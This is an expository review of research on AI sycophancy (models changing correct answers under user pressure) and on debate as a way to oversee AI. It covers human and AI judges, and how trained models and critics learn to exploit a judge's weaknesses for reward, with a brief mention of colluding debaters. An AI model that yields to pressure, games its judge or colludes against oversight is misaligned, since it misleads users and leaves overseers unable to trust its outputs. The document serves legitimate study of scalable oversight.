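Shapira and colleagues tested whether larger models behave similarly, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The sentence attributed that option to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

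Apparently credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than users did, and users had somewhat more influence than an uncredentialed third party. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy, which ranged from 20% to 90%, models more often followed sources with higher stated accuracy. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

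A reasonable listener would treat testimony in roughly this way, even though every endorsed answer in these tests was wrong. A model might still doubt that the textbook endorsed the answer, because in most versions its only evidence was a sentence in the prompt.

In a further comparison, half the questions were ones a model had initially got wrong, and on these the user or the credible source endorsed the right answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and Opus 5 only 21%, so a test of sycophancy alone would have favoured Opus 5. But Opus 5 also adopted the credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

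The sources endorsed right and wrong answers equally often, so these averages limit how often each model could have accepted either kind. Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the credible sources' correct answers, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of their wrong ones. Opus 5 therefore missed many useful corrections, and an invented textbook would easily have misled Sonnet 5. Which model was nearer to the warranted response depends on how reliable such sources usually are and how often people invent them.

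Telling models not to defer to users had a similar side effect. It also made them agree less with credible sources, even when the instructions mentioned only users. Across the frontier models, the reductions in agreement with users and with sources had a correlation of 0.87.

### Answers that the user will never see

The first of the four tests, removing the audience, can also be run on models. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. To check that the models had understood, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and gave them a separate choice in which the audience determined which option earned the most points. The user's false belief moved models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both conditions.

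People often conform less when others can't see their answers. When Asch let students write their answers privately, conformity fell to about a third of its earlier level. The models' agreement doesn't depend on who is watching, so by this test it resembles acceptance more than compliance.

The comparison has limits. Shapira and colleagues told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have removed any reason to please the user even when the user could see the answer. *Sweet Talkers* reports that Kim and Khashabi (2025) found models significantly more likely to defer when a challenge came as conversational feedback than when researchers presented it as an evaluation task. This suggests that models may be less sycophantic as judges than in conversation. A model may also have learned to agree because agreement brought approval in training,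 and may keep agreeing no matter who reads the answer.

### Scoring models against Bayes' rule

Both research teams relied on questions with known answers, which are scarce in ethics and in predictions about negotiations. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, checked whether a model's stated probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked the model how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it didn't, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the first three probabilities determine what the last should be.

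The researchers then added an opinion that the outcome would occur, attributing it either to a named third party or to the user. The third party served as a control, because anyone's opinion may carry some information. All six models moved further towards the user's opinion than towards the third party's. This extra shift multiplied the estimated odds of the outcome by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.9 for Llama 3.2 3B and 3.2 for the still smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

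The models differed in how much of their deference was specific to users. With GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion alone produced about four-fifths of the total shift. The two small Llama models hardly moved towards the third party's opinion.

Deferring to the user increased a model's error when its estimate was already too high and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. This follows almost by definition, but it means a sycophantic model can look more rational by accident, because the user's opinion moves its estimate towards the figure the evidence supports. The method also leaves the user's opinion out of its target probability, so even a small, reasonable shift towards a well-informed user can count as error. And a model can be perfectly consistent while all its probabilities are badly wrong.

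Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B to give more consistent probabilities. In one version, the user's extra influence fell from a factor of 3.2 to about 1.1, but the third party's influence rose from almost nothing to a factor of about 1.9. The model had largely stopped giving extra weight to users' opinions, though opinions offered without evidence still shifted its probabilities a good deal.

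### Longer conversations

Most of these tests involve one or two messages, but real users may press a point for much longer. In the FIGS benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, one language model plays a user who sends five messages, adapting each to the replies, and another judges the transcript. Separate rules require the tested model to keep a supported position when the user insists, expresses distress or appeals to status, and to change its position when the user provides new facts or reasoning.

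For example, a team leader tells a model that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The model should keep that position if the leader only demands its support, but revise it if the leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits doing it on purpose.

The sycophancy failure rates of eight widely used models ranged from 26.2% of scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Of these failures, 94% came after the first reply. The rates overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, if a DeepSeek model failed either one, kept a version it had failed. On average, models broke the rule about resisting pressure in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios, but they never broke the rule about updating on evidence.

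An instruction to put accuracy first reduced Gemini's failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, and still no model failed to update. This seems to contradict the trade-off in the other studies, but only about 54 of the 390 sycophancy scenarios tested updating, and evidence as plain as a confession may be too easy to accept. Because no model failed, the test can't show whether the instruction partly weakened their ability to update.

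The instruction also made Gemini worse at acknowledging what users say about their feelings and circumstances. In the 110 scenarios where the benchmark scores this, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a third prompt to do well on both measures. With that prompt, Gemini's sycophancy failure rate was 24.9%, and it almost never failed on acknowledgment. A model can therefore be much firmer about the facts without being cold, although the researchers tuned that prompt using their own scoring rules.

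### Pressure and evidence in competition

In a real dispute, an unsupported opinion and a relevant document may arrive together. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoPE-Bench to test this. The benchmark presents each question in six ways. In one of them, a passage supports a new answer while the user insists on a different new answer. The model has already answered the question correctly without the passage or the user's claim, so its final choice shows whether it kept its own answer, followed the passage or followed the user.

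Qwen3.5-9B followed a conflicting passage 57% of the time when the passage came alone, but 44% when the user also pushed a different answer. It followed the user in 22.5% of the combined cases.

The researchers then had the model quote which parts of the message were user pressure and which were relevant information. While the model answered, the method reduced its attention to the pressure and increased its attention to the information. Qwen3.5-9B now followed the passage in 58.2% of the combined cases and the user in 5.5%. The improvement depended on choosing the right words, since applying the method to the same number of random words gave worse results than leaving the model alone. Completely masking the user's opinion made the model less accurate when the user was right.

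CoPE-Bench oddly counts a model as correct when it follows conflicting passages that are deliberately false. That is defensible when the passage is detailed and the model has no reason to distrust it. In part of the benchmark, however, the "information" is a short note stating one of the wrong options. Such a note gives little more reason to change an answer than the user's opinion does, so a model that ignores both may be responding well. The results show that researchers can adjust the influence of two kinds of text separately, but not that the model can tell whether a document deserves to be believed.

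### Approval-seeking or misweighted evidence

Researchers disagree about what causes sycophancy. The older explanation is that training rewards models for agreeing with users, because people and the models trained on their preferences often favour well-written answers that do so. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with them too readily. Jittham attributes this behaviour to excessive optimisation for agreement, and thinks the same explanation fits models' growing agreement under pushback, but did not examine the models' internal workings.

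Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is mainly a failure to weigh evidence. Models revise their answers in response to information in a prompt, which is usually helpful, but they give too much weight to the user's unsupported claims. The greater influence of credible sources and the private-grader result support this view. Experiments by Ma and colleagues also support it, because all four models made fewer corrections when the user presented the reference note as an opinion. If sycophancy were mainly a tendency to please the user, they should have made more.

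Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training to see when sycophancy appears. Models first learn to predict text, then imitate example conversations, and then learn from preferences between responses. The preference stage increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In all three families, the models that had only learned to predict text changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the finished models did.

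This makes it hard to blame preference training for all sycophancy, but doesn't rule it out as a cause. The models were small, and other models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred responses in the training data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, according to a measure of the models' internal activity. Some of the rebuttals in their test of factual answers offered reasons or citations, so not every changed answer was a response to pressure alone.

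Sycophancy may also have more than one cause. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed forms of sycophancy that produced very similar text but distinct patterns inside a model. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual sycophancy also produce excessive praise or moral validation. A model could, for example, change an answer about chemistry because it misweighs evidence, but praise a bad poem because of approval-seeking.

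Both explanations can also apply to the same answer, since training for approval may have taught a model to give users' claims too much weight. Experiments could still separate their effects. Shapira and colleagues varied the stated accuracy of outside sources but not of users. If a user had been wrong on 80% of earlier questions, a model that weighs evidence should discount their opinion, whereas a model trained into seeking approval should keep agreeing. Researchers could also tell the model that the person rating its answer disagrees with the user, or that the user would be pleased to be corrected. They could also train copies of one early model on two sets of preferences, only one of which rewards agreement, and compare how far each copy follows users and equally informed third parties. If approval is the main cause, rewarding agreement should increase deference to users more than to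 third parties.

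## How well human judges decide between arguing AIs

When a single AI argues with people about a question they are unsure of, it persuades them of a wrong answer almost as often as a right one. In debate, the AI argues against an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, base the method on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They call this an empirical question, and most of the evidence on human judges dates from 2022 or later.

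### Why an opponent should help

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person might never have thought of the passport, but can judge each objection once a debater raises it. The debaters don't have to cover everything that matters about Alaska and Bali, because each has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case.

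A debate can let a judge settle a claim that would take too long to check directly. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 numbers (2 to the power of 20). The judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time for a million checks. If the opponent says the total is wrong, the first debater must give separate totals for the lower and upper halves. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. They keep splitting in the same way, and after 20 splits in all they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. An honest first debater will pass that check, because the total for any half the opponent picks will be correct.

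In complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, a judge limited to fast calculations can settle problems in the class NP by checking one AI's answer. Irving and colleagues prove that with two perfect debaters, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, because people are less reliable than a checking procedure. A judge may already believe the falsehood that one debater opens with, and the correction may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They also describe a measurable sign of failure. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate, the method isn't working.

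Their proposal lets both debaters choose what to argue, even if they choose the same answer. Most experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer, which isn't quite lying, because the debater may not believe the answer is false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that, on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, models persuaded an AI judge more often when they defended positions they already held. This supports the idea that insincerity is a handicap, but a debater who sincerely believed something false wouldn't have it.

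### The first experiments

The earliest tests with human judges found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer about a long text they hadn't read in full, and the judges became no more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer exchanges, mostly between experienced student debaters. The debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read, and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after these debates and 74% after consultancies,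 in which one person argued unopposed. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing (78%, against 80% for consultancy), partly because GPT-4 defended wrong answers badly when it argued alone.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the stories and verified quotations but had stronger models argue, choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each turn. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge many kinds of task. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, except where the debaters had information the judge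 lacked.

That exception explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. Debate helped most when debaters knew something the judge didn't and could prove it with a quotation that neither side could fake. Carro and colleagues blame the early failures on short debates without full access to the information. The debaters' skill also mattered, since the same format produced a clear lead with trained student debaters but none with GPT-4.

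Much of debate's benefit may come from the judge hearing both sides, even if they never answer each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge read either a debate or two separate one-sided cases, one for each answer. On easier questions, it was right 82.5% of the time after debates and 82.2% after separate cases, compared with 73.5% after a single one-sided case. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Debate beat the single case by nine points on both sets, but separate cases achieved 8.7 of those points on the easier questions and 5.3 on the harder ones without any rebuttal. Debate's advantage over a single case is therefore weak evidence that lies are hard to defend against an opponent.

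### Judges whose first answers are on record

Carro and colleagues recorded what people believed before a debate, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction. They analysed 507 judgments, each from a different person, across five versions of the experiment. People first chose between a true and a false general belief, for example about whether anyone has developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research that led nowhere, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the main version, they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half the people in each version started with the wrong general belief.

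Of the 92 people in the main version, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. They corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers (35%) and abandoned 4 of their 38 right ones (11%). Another 80 people questioned a single AI instead, and the number who were right fell from 41 (51.3%) to 39 (48.8%). They corrected 16 of their 39 wrong answers (41%) and abandoned 18 of their 41 right ones (44%). The two groups corrected wrong answers at similar rates, but the people who questioned a single AI abandoned right answers about four times as often. With groups this small, chance could explain the difference in final accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain the large gap in abandonment.

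The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. Two other groups read debates and answered again in the same way before discussing the question with others. After reading, their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all 324 people who did this, accuracy rose by about 10 points. They corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned 16% of their right ones.

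Judges' confidence rose more after consultancies than after debates, even though consultancies didn't make them more accurate overall. On average, it went from 57 to 73 after consultancies and from 58 to 68 in the main debate version. After debates, more confident judges were more often right. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. But those who were at least 85% confident were right only 75% of the time, so they were still overconfident.

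Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question, much as Trouche and colleagues did with new puzzles. For example, someone who had read the debate about the 1970s ban might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Learning from the debate that supersonic airliners had carried passengers would give them a reason to choose the commercial flight. Of the 89 people in this version, 58.4% answered the related question correctly, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate.

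The researchers conclude that the benefit carries over, but the gain wasn't statistically significant, and the interval around the 58.4%, from 49% to 67%, includes the rate expected from guessing. Because the two percentages come from different questions, we also can't tell from them how many people corrected an error. The debaters were told to argue from the same general belief throughout, which should have made it easier to carry the lesson over.

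### Judges with firm opinions

Few people have strong feelings about the history of supersonic flight. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 because many people do have strong opinions about it. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing sources that the researchers had supplied, and the judge could question either of them. In the consultancies, one copy argued for a verdict that was right about half the time. People completed 448 sessions of each kind. (The researchers also used claims about climate change, but only AI judges assessed those.)

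Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Mainstream judges and sceptics both improved by about seven points during debates, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. In the paper's summary, debate's advantage is 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare final accuracy after debates with final accuracy after consultancies, not how much each group improved during debates.

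Before the debates, the sceptics were nearly as accurate as the others, at 62% compared with 64%. A general outlook doesn't tell someone whether a specific claim is true. Someone who believes in masks, for example, still has to work out whether homemade cloth ones filter less well than surgical ones. The study therefore shows that debate can help people with opposing outlooks, but not that it can correct people whose outlook has made them much less accurate.

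We can calculate correction and abandonment rates for both studies from the published percentages. The debate figures for Carro and colleagues combine the three groups who read a debate and answered the same question again.

| Study and format | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
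| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

Debate didn't correct more errors than consultancy in either study. Its only advantage was that people kept more of their right answers, presumably because one of the debaters was defending those answers.

But an opposing AI also defends judges' wrong answers. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it 75% of the time when a single AI argued for the right one, but only 45% of the time in debates, where a second AI always defended the wrong answer. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time when a single AI argued against it.

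Whether an opponent improves accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the single AI would have been right. Judges in the consultancies ended up right 84% of the time when the AI argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If the AI had argued for the truth in three cases out of four, and the judges had behaved in the same way, their accuracy would have been

0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%

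This is slightly better than the 70% they achieved with debate, and the two formats would give equal accuracy if the AI were right about 70% of the time. Averages like these can hide how often judges catch the AI when it is wrong, which is what an overseer cares about most. With consultancy, judges were right in only 37% of those cases. They should do much better with debate, although a real AI's mistakes would probably involve harder claims than this study's.

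### Refusing to move

Judges can also fail by refusing to change their minds when the evidence supports it. People in the study by Carro and colleagues kept 65% of their wrong answers after reading a debate in which one side explained the truth. In the study's main version, those who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20% right to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who were wrong and less than 40% confident corrected 62% of their answers, while those more than 70% confident corrected 33%.

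Not all of these people were stubborn, since someone who starts out very sure can rightly lose some confidence and still keep their answer. Changes in confidence are more informative than changes of answer, and Rahman and colleagues report that about 59% of judges moved towards the truth after a debate. Some of the judges who didn't move, or who moved away from the truth, may have had good reason if the false side made the better case.

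In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people much more opportunity to find the truth. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first estimate and then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to look into.

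GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants could have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers scored 73% using web searches alone, and two of them did better than all 106 others. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. In the second part of the study, a bonus of $15 for each right answer didn't prevent this.

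One of the Lojban questions suggests how research can mislead people in this way. Participants chose the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options began with the same words and differed only in the verb, yet the list of suggested checks for this question included the shared opening. A participant who confirmed that GPT-4 had read the opening correctly learned almost nothing about which option was better, but may have trusted GPT-4's answer more as a result. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often become more confident in a whole answer after confirming one detail.

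They call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The study doesn't quite isolate it, because everyone in the main comparison had seen GPT-4's answer before starting their research. A wrong answer from a capable model may also have more support online than a careless wrong answer, so that even an unbiased search would favour it. Either way, a judge who knows the AI's answer, and knows that the AI is usually right, may find it hard to use evidence that it is wrong this time. Recchia and colleagues point out that this could easily happen in practice, for instance when someone must decide whether to trust a generally impressive system.

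In another experiment from the same paper, 192 people each chatted with an older model about four questions, one of which it had got wrong when asked directly. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the model had got wrong, where oversight matters most, those who had read both arguments did better. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

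### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues had suggested that several judges might do better than one, especially if better judges counted for more. Carro and colleagues tested this after the experiment by grouping people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. The panels' accuracy by majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study. The advantage of weighting was small, at two panels out of 72.

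Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges share. If three judges make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, and 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. In the weighted votes, panels where most members had started with the right general belief were right 86% of the time after the debate, compared with 44% for panels where most had started with the wrong one.

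Discussion made people more confident but no more accurate. Of the 127 people who talked about a debate in small groups after reading it, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Seven gave up right answers and six corrected wrong ones.

AI judges gave way to one another more often. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told each copy which general belief to start with. In panels of three, copies in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. The pattern reversed when the researchers mixed different models and gave them varied personas. Minority judges in those panels of seven gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28%. The human groups changed too few answers to allow the same comparison. Some Claude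 copies may have been dropping an assigned role instead of changing a belief.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges working alone. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been chance, and from 72% to 48% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The stronger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from the debates and many chances to be misled. In the study of COVID-19 claims, AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for people.

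### How much of the gain is warranted

A correct verdict doesn't show that the judge followed the better argument. Some people will switch sides after any debate, perhaps because they were unsure or because one side was more fluent, and if they started out wrong, the switch counts as a correction. If people switch for such reasons equally often whether they start out right or wrong, the abandonment rate estimates the share who would have switched regardless of the truth. For Carro and colleagues, that share is 16% of the 167 wrong answers, or about 27. This leaves about 31 of the 58 corrections that depended on which side was true. For Rahman and colleagues, the same calculation leaves about 49 of 74.

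By this estimate, between half and two-thirds of the corrections depended on the truth. The actual share may be lower, because people who are right often know something that makes them harder to persuade. If so, the abandonment rate understates how readily people who are wrong switch for no good reason.

Judges can also favour the true side for reasons other than its evidence. The debaters in both studies were general-purpose assistants trained to be truthful but not to win debates, so they may have argued less forcefully for falsehoods. Carro and colleagues told theirs to keep to a consistent line of reasoning because they feared that both debaters would otherwise drift towards the same position. A judge who sided with the more assured speaker might do well with such debaters, but would do no better than chance if both sides learned to sound equally sure. In an experiment by Liu, Rashkovan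 and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, changing the presentation but not the evidence shifted the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points on average.

Khan and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because greater persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. But they made their debaters more persuasive by selecting among drafts, which is a much weaker pressure than training. Their debaters could also settle many disputes with a verified quotation, whereas judges can't check most claims about COVID-19 or aviation that way during a debate.

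The samples are also small. Carro and colleagues had between 80 and 127 people in each version, and the 896 sessions in the study by Rahman and colleagues came from only 68 people, so each person's habits affect the results a lot.

Carro and colleagues also had people read finished debates but exchange messages with the single AI in consultancies. Their judges may have abandoned fewer right answers after debates partly because nobody was answering them personally. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since Rahman and colleagues let judges ask questions in both formats, and those judges still abandoned fewer right answers after debates. Recchia and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues found little difference between consultancies with and without questions from the judge.

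Judges who take part in a debate and control when it ends can stop it too early, a mistake that readers of a finished transcript can't make. Michael and colleagues let judges stop whenever they liked, with a small penalty for each extra round, and examined the roughly 25 debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before either debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

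## Oversight procedures that allow for yielding judges

A judge's weaknesses are a bigger problem for a developer who trains a model on thousands of verdicts than for someone who reads one debate to decide whom to believe. The reader can tolerate them as long as the verdict is better than a guess, but the developer's model changes in response to the verdicts.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's arguments for right answers and 60% of its arguments for wrong ones. An acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. If half of the model's answers are right, an answer the judge accepts has a 57% chance of being right.

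Suppose the developer trains the model and gives it one point each time the judge accepts its answer. On 100 questions, with 50 right answers, it earns 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.6 = 70 points. If it learns the right answers to 20 more questions, it earns 74. But it also earns 74 if it learns no new answers and its arguments for wrong answers become slightly more convincing, so that the judge accepts 68% of them instead of 60%. A developer who sees only the points can't tell which happened.

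| Wrong arguments accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.33 | 57% | 70 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 53% | 75 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 50% | 80 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 47% | 85 |

The model is right half the time in every row, yet its score keeps rising. At 80%, an acceptance is no longer evidence that the answer is right, and right answers earn no more than wrong ones. At 90%, wrong answers earn more than right ones.

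How easily a model learns to exploit a judge depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. One judge might have a 60% chance of accepting any given wrong argument. Correct arguments still earn more on average over many verdicts. Another judge might always accept a certain kind of wrong argument, which makes up 60% of them, and always reject the rest. Both judges would get the same score on a test, but a model trained on the second judge's verdicts can earn full marks by producing only the kind that the judge accepts. Yielding is mostly the second kind of mistake, since people tend to give way to the same things each time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that training will have this effect on AI research agents, leaving mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

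### When a critic helps the judge

A critic can help a judge accept fewer wrong arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested this with five pairs of AI models. In each pair, the weaker model judged the stronger one's answers to programming problems or visual logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, the stronger model gave an answer and defended it. In the debates, another copy of the stronger model read the answer, said whether it agreed, and argued for its view.

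The researchers scored judges on how well they labelled both right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. If the judge in the example accepted 50% of wrong answers instead of 60%, the value of an acceptance would rise from 1.33 to 1.6.

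Two things distinguished the successful pairs. The critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was after reading the answer alone. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough. The judge in the successful pairs also usually checked the critique. In a sample of correct verdicts, these judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of full debates. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking 82% of the time when given only the defence, but 31% of the time when also given a critique, which it mostly summarised.

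Taking a critic's word without checking can be reasonable if the critic has a good record, but the judges that did so here had critics no better than themselves. Because the same two pairs lacked both a judge that checks and a better critic, the experiment can't show whether a judge that checks would benefit from a mediocre critic, or whether a trusting judge would benefit from an excellent one. The successful pairs also included the most capable models, and five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from those of general ability.

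Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second defender didn't give the same benefit, so judges weren't just benefiting from more text. The paper suggests a shorter procedure of an answer, one independent critique and a verdict, which would also give human judges less time to tire. But people may need the later rounds more than these models did, since human judges who could end a debate themselves sometimes stopped too early.

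### Training on the verdicts

The models in those five pairs didn't learn from the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues (August 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play the critic, whose reward was the share of unfavourable votes.

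Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% before falling, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training on the right answers. The steadiness matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

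Later rounds did help a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fewer than 50 words, its verdicts stayed more reliable if the solver could reply to the critic. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. A judge that can't solve the problem alone has to rely more on the debate, and people overseeing advanced AI will often be in that position.

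The critic learned to nitpick rather than to be honest, even in runs where it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must argue the case whatever the facts. They can tolerate this because they would deploy only the solver. They had to cap critiques at between 50 and 150 words to stop the critic winning by length alone, but the cap may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. They think debate training will by default teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

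The judge that gave in to long critiques could also be hard to persuade of the truth. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, although another version that only had to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too erratic.

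These results all come from maths problems whose final answers a program can check. The accuracy figures count a right answer as correct even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. A person judging a superhuman system may also fail in different ways from a small model judging a larger related model. With debate, the model needed more training steps to reach its peak performance. Debate also works only if both players try to win, because two AIs that colluded could fool the judge.

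### What the theory assumes about people

Mathematical work on debate mostly assumes that the judge is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) represents human judgment as an oracle, which returns the correct answer whenever the protocol consults it. The paper addresses a different weakness, which is that a dishonest debater can split a claim into parts so that one part must be false but neither debater can find out which. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime, while finding its factors may be practically impossible. A debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and say that each range contains none. The opponent knows that this is false for at least one range but can't tell which.

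In prover-estimator debate, one AI (the prover) splits the claim into parts, and the other (the estimator) says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part where it thinks the estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that part until they reach a question a person can judge. If the estimator knows only that one of ten parts is false, it can give each a 90% chance. If the prover can't find the false part either, it will usually pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only ten points, and earn little.

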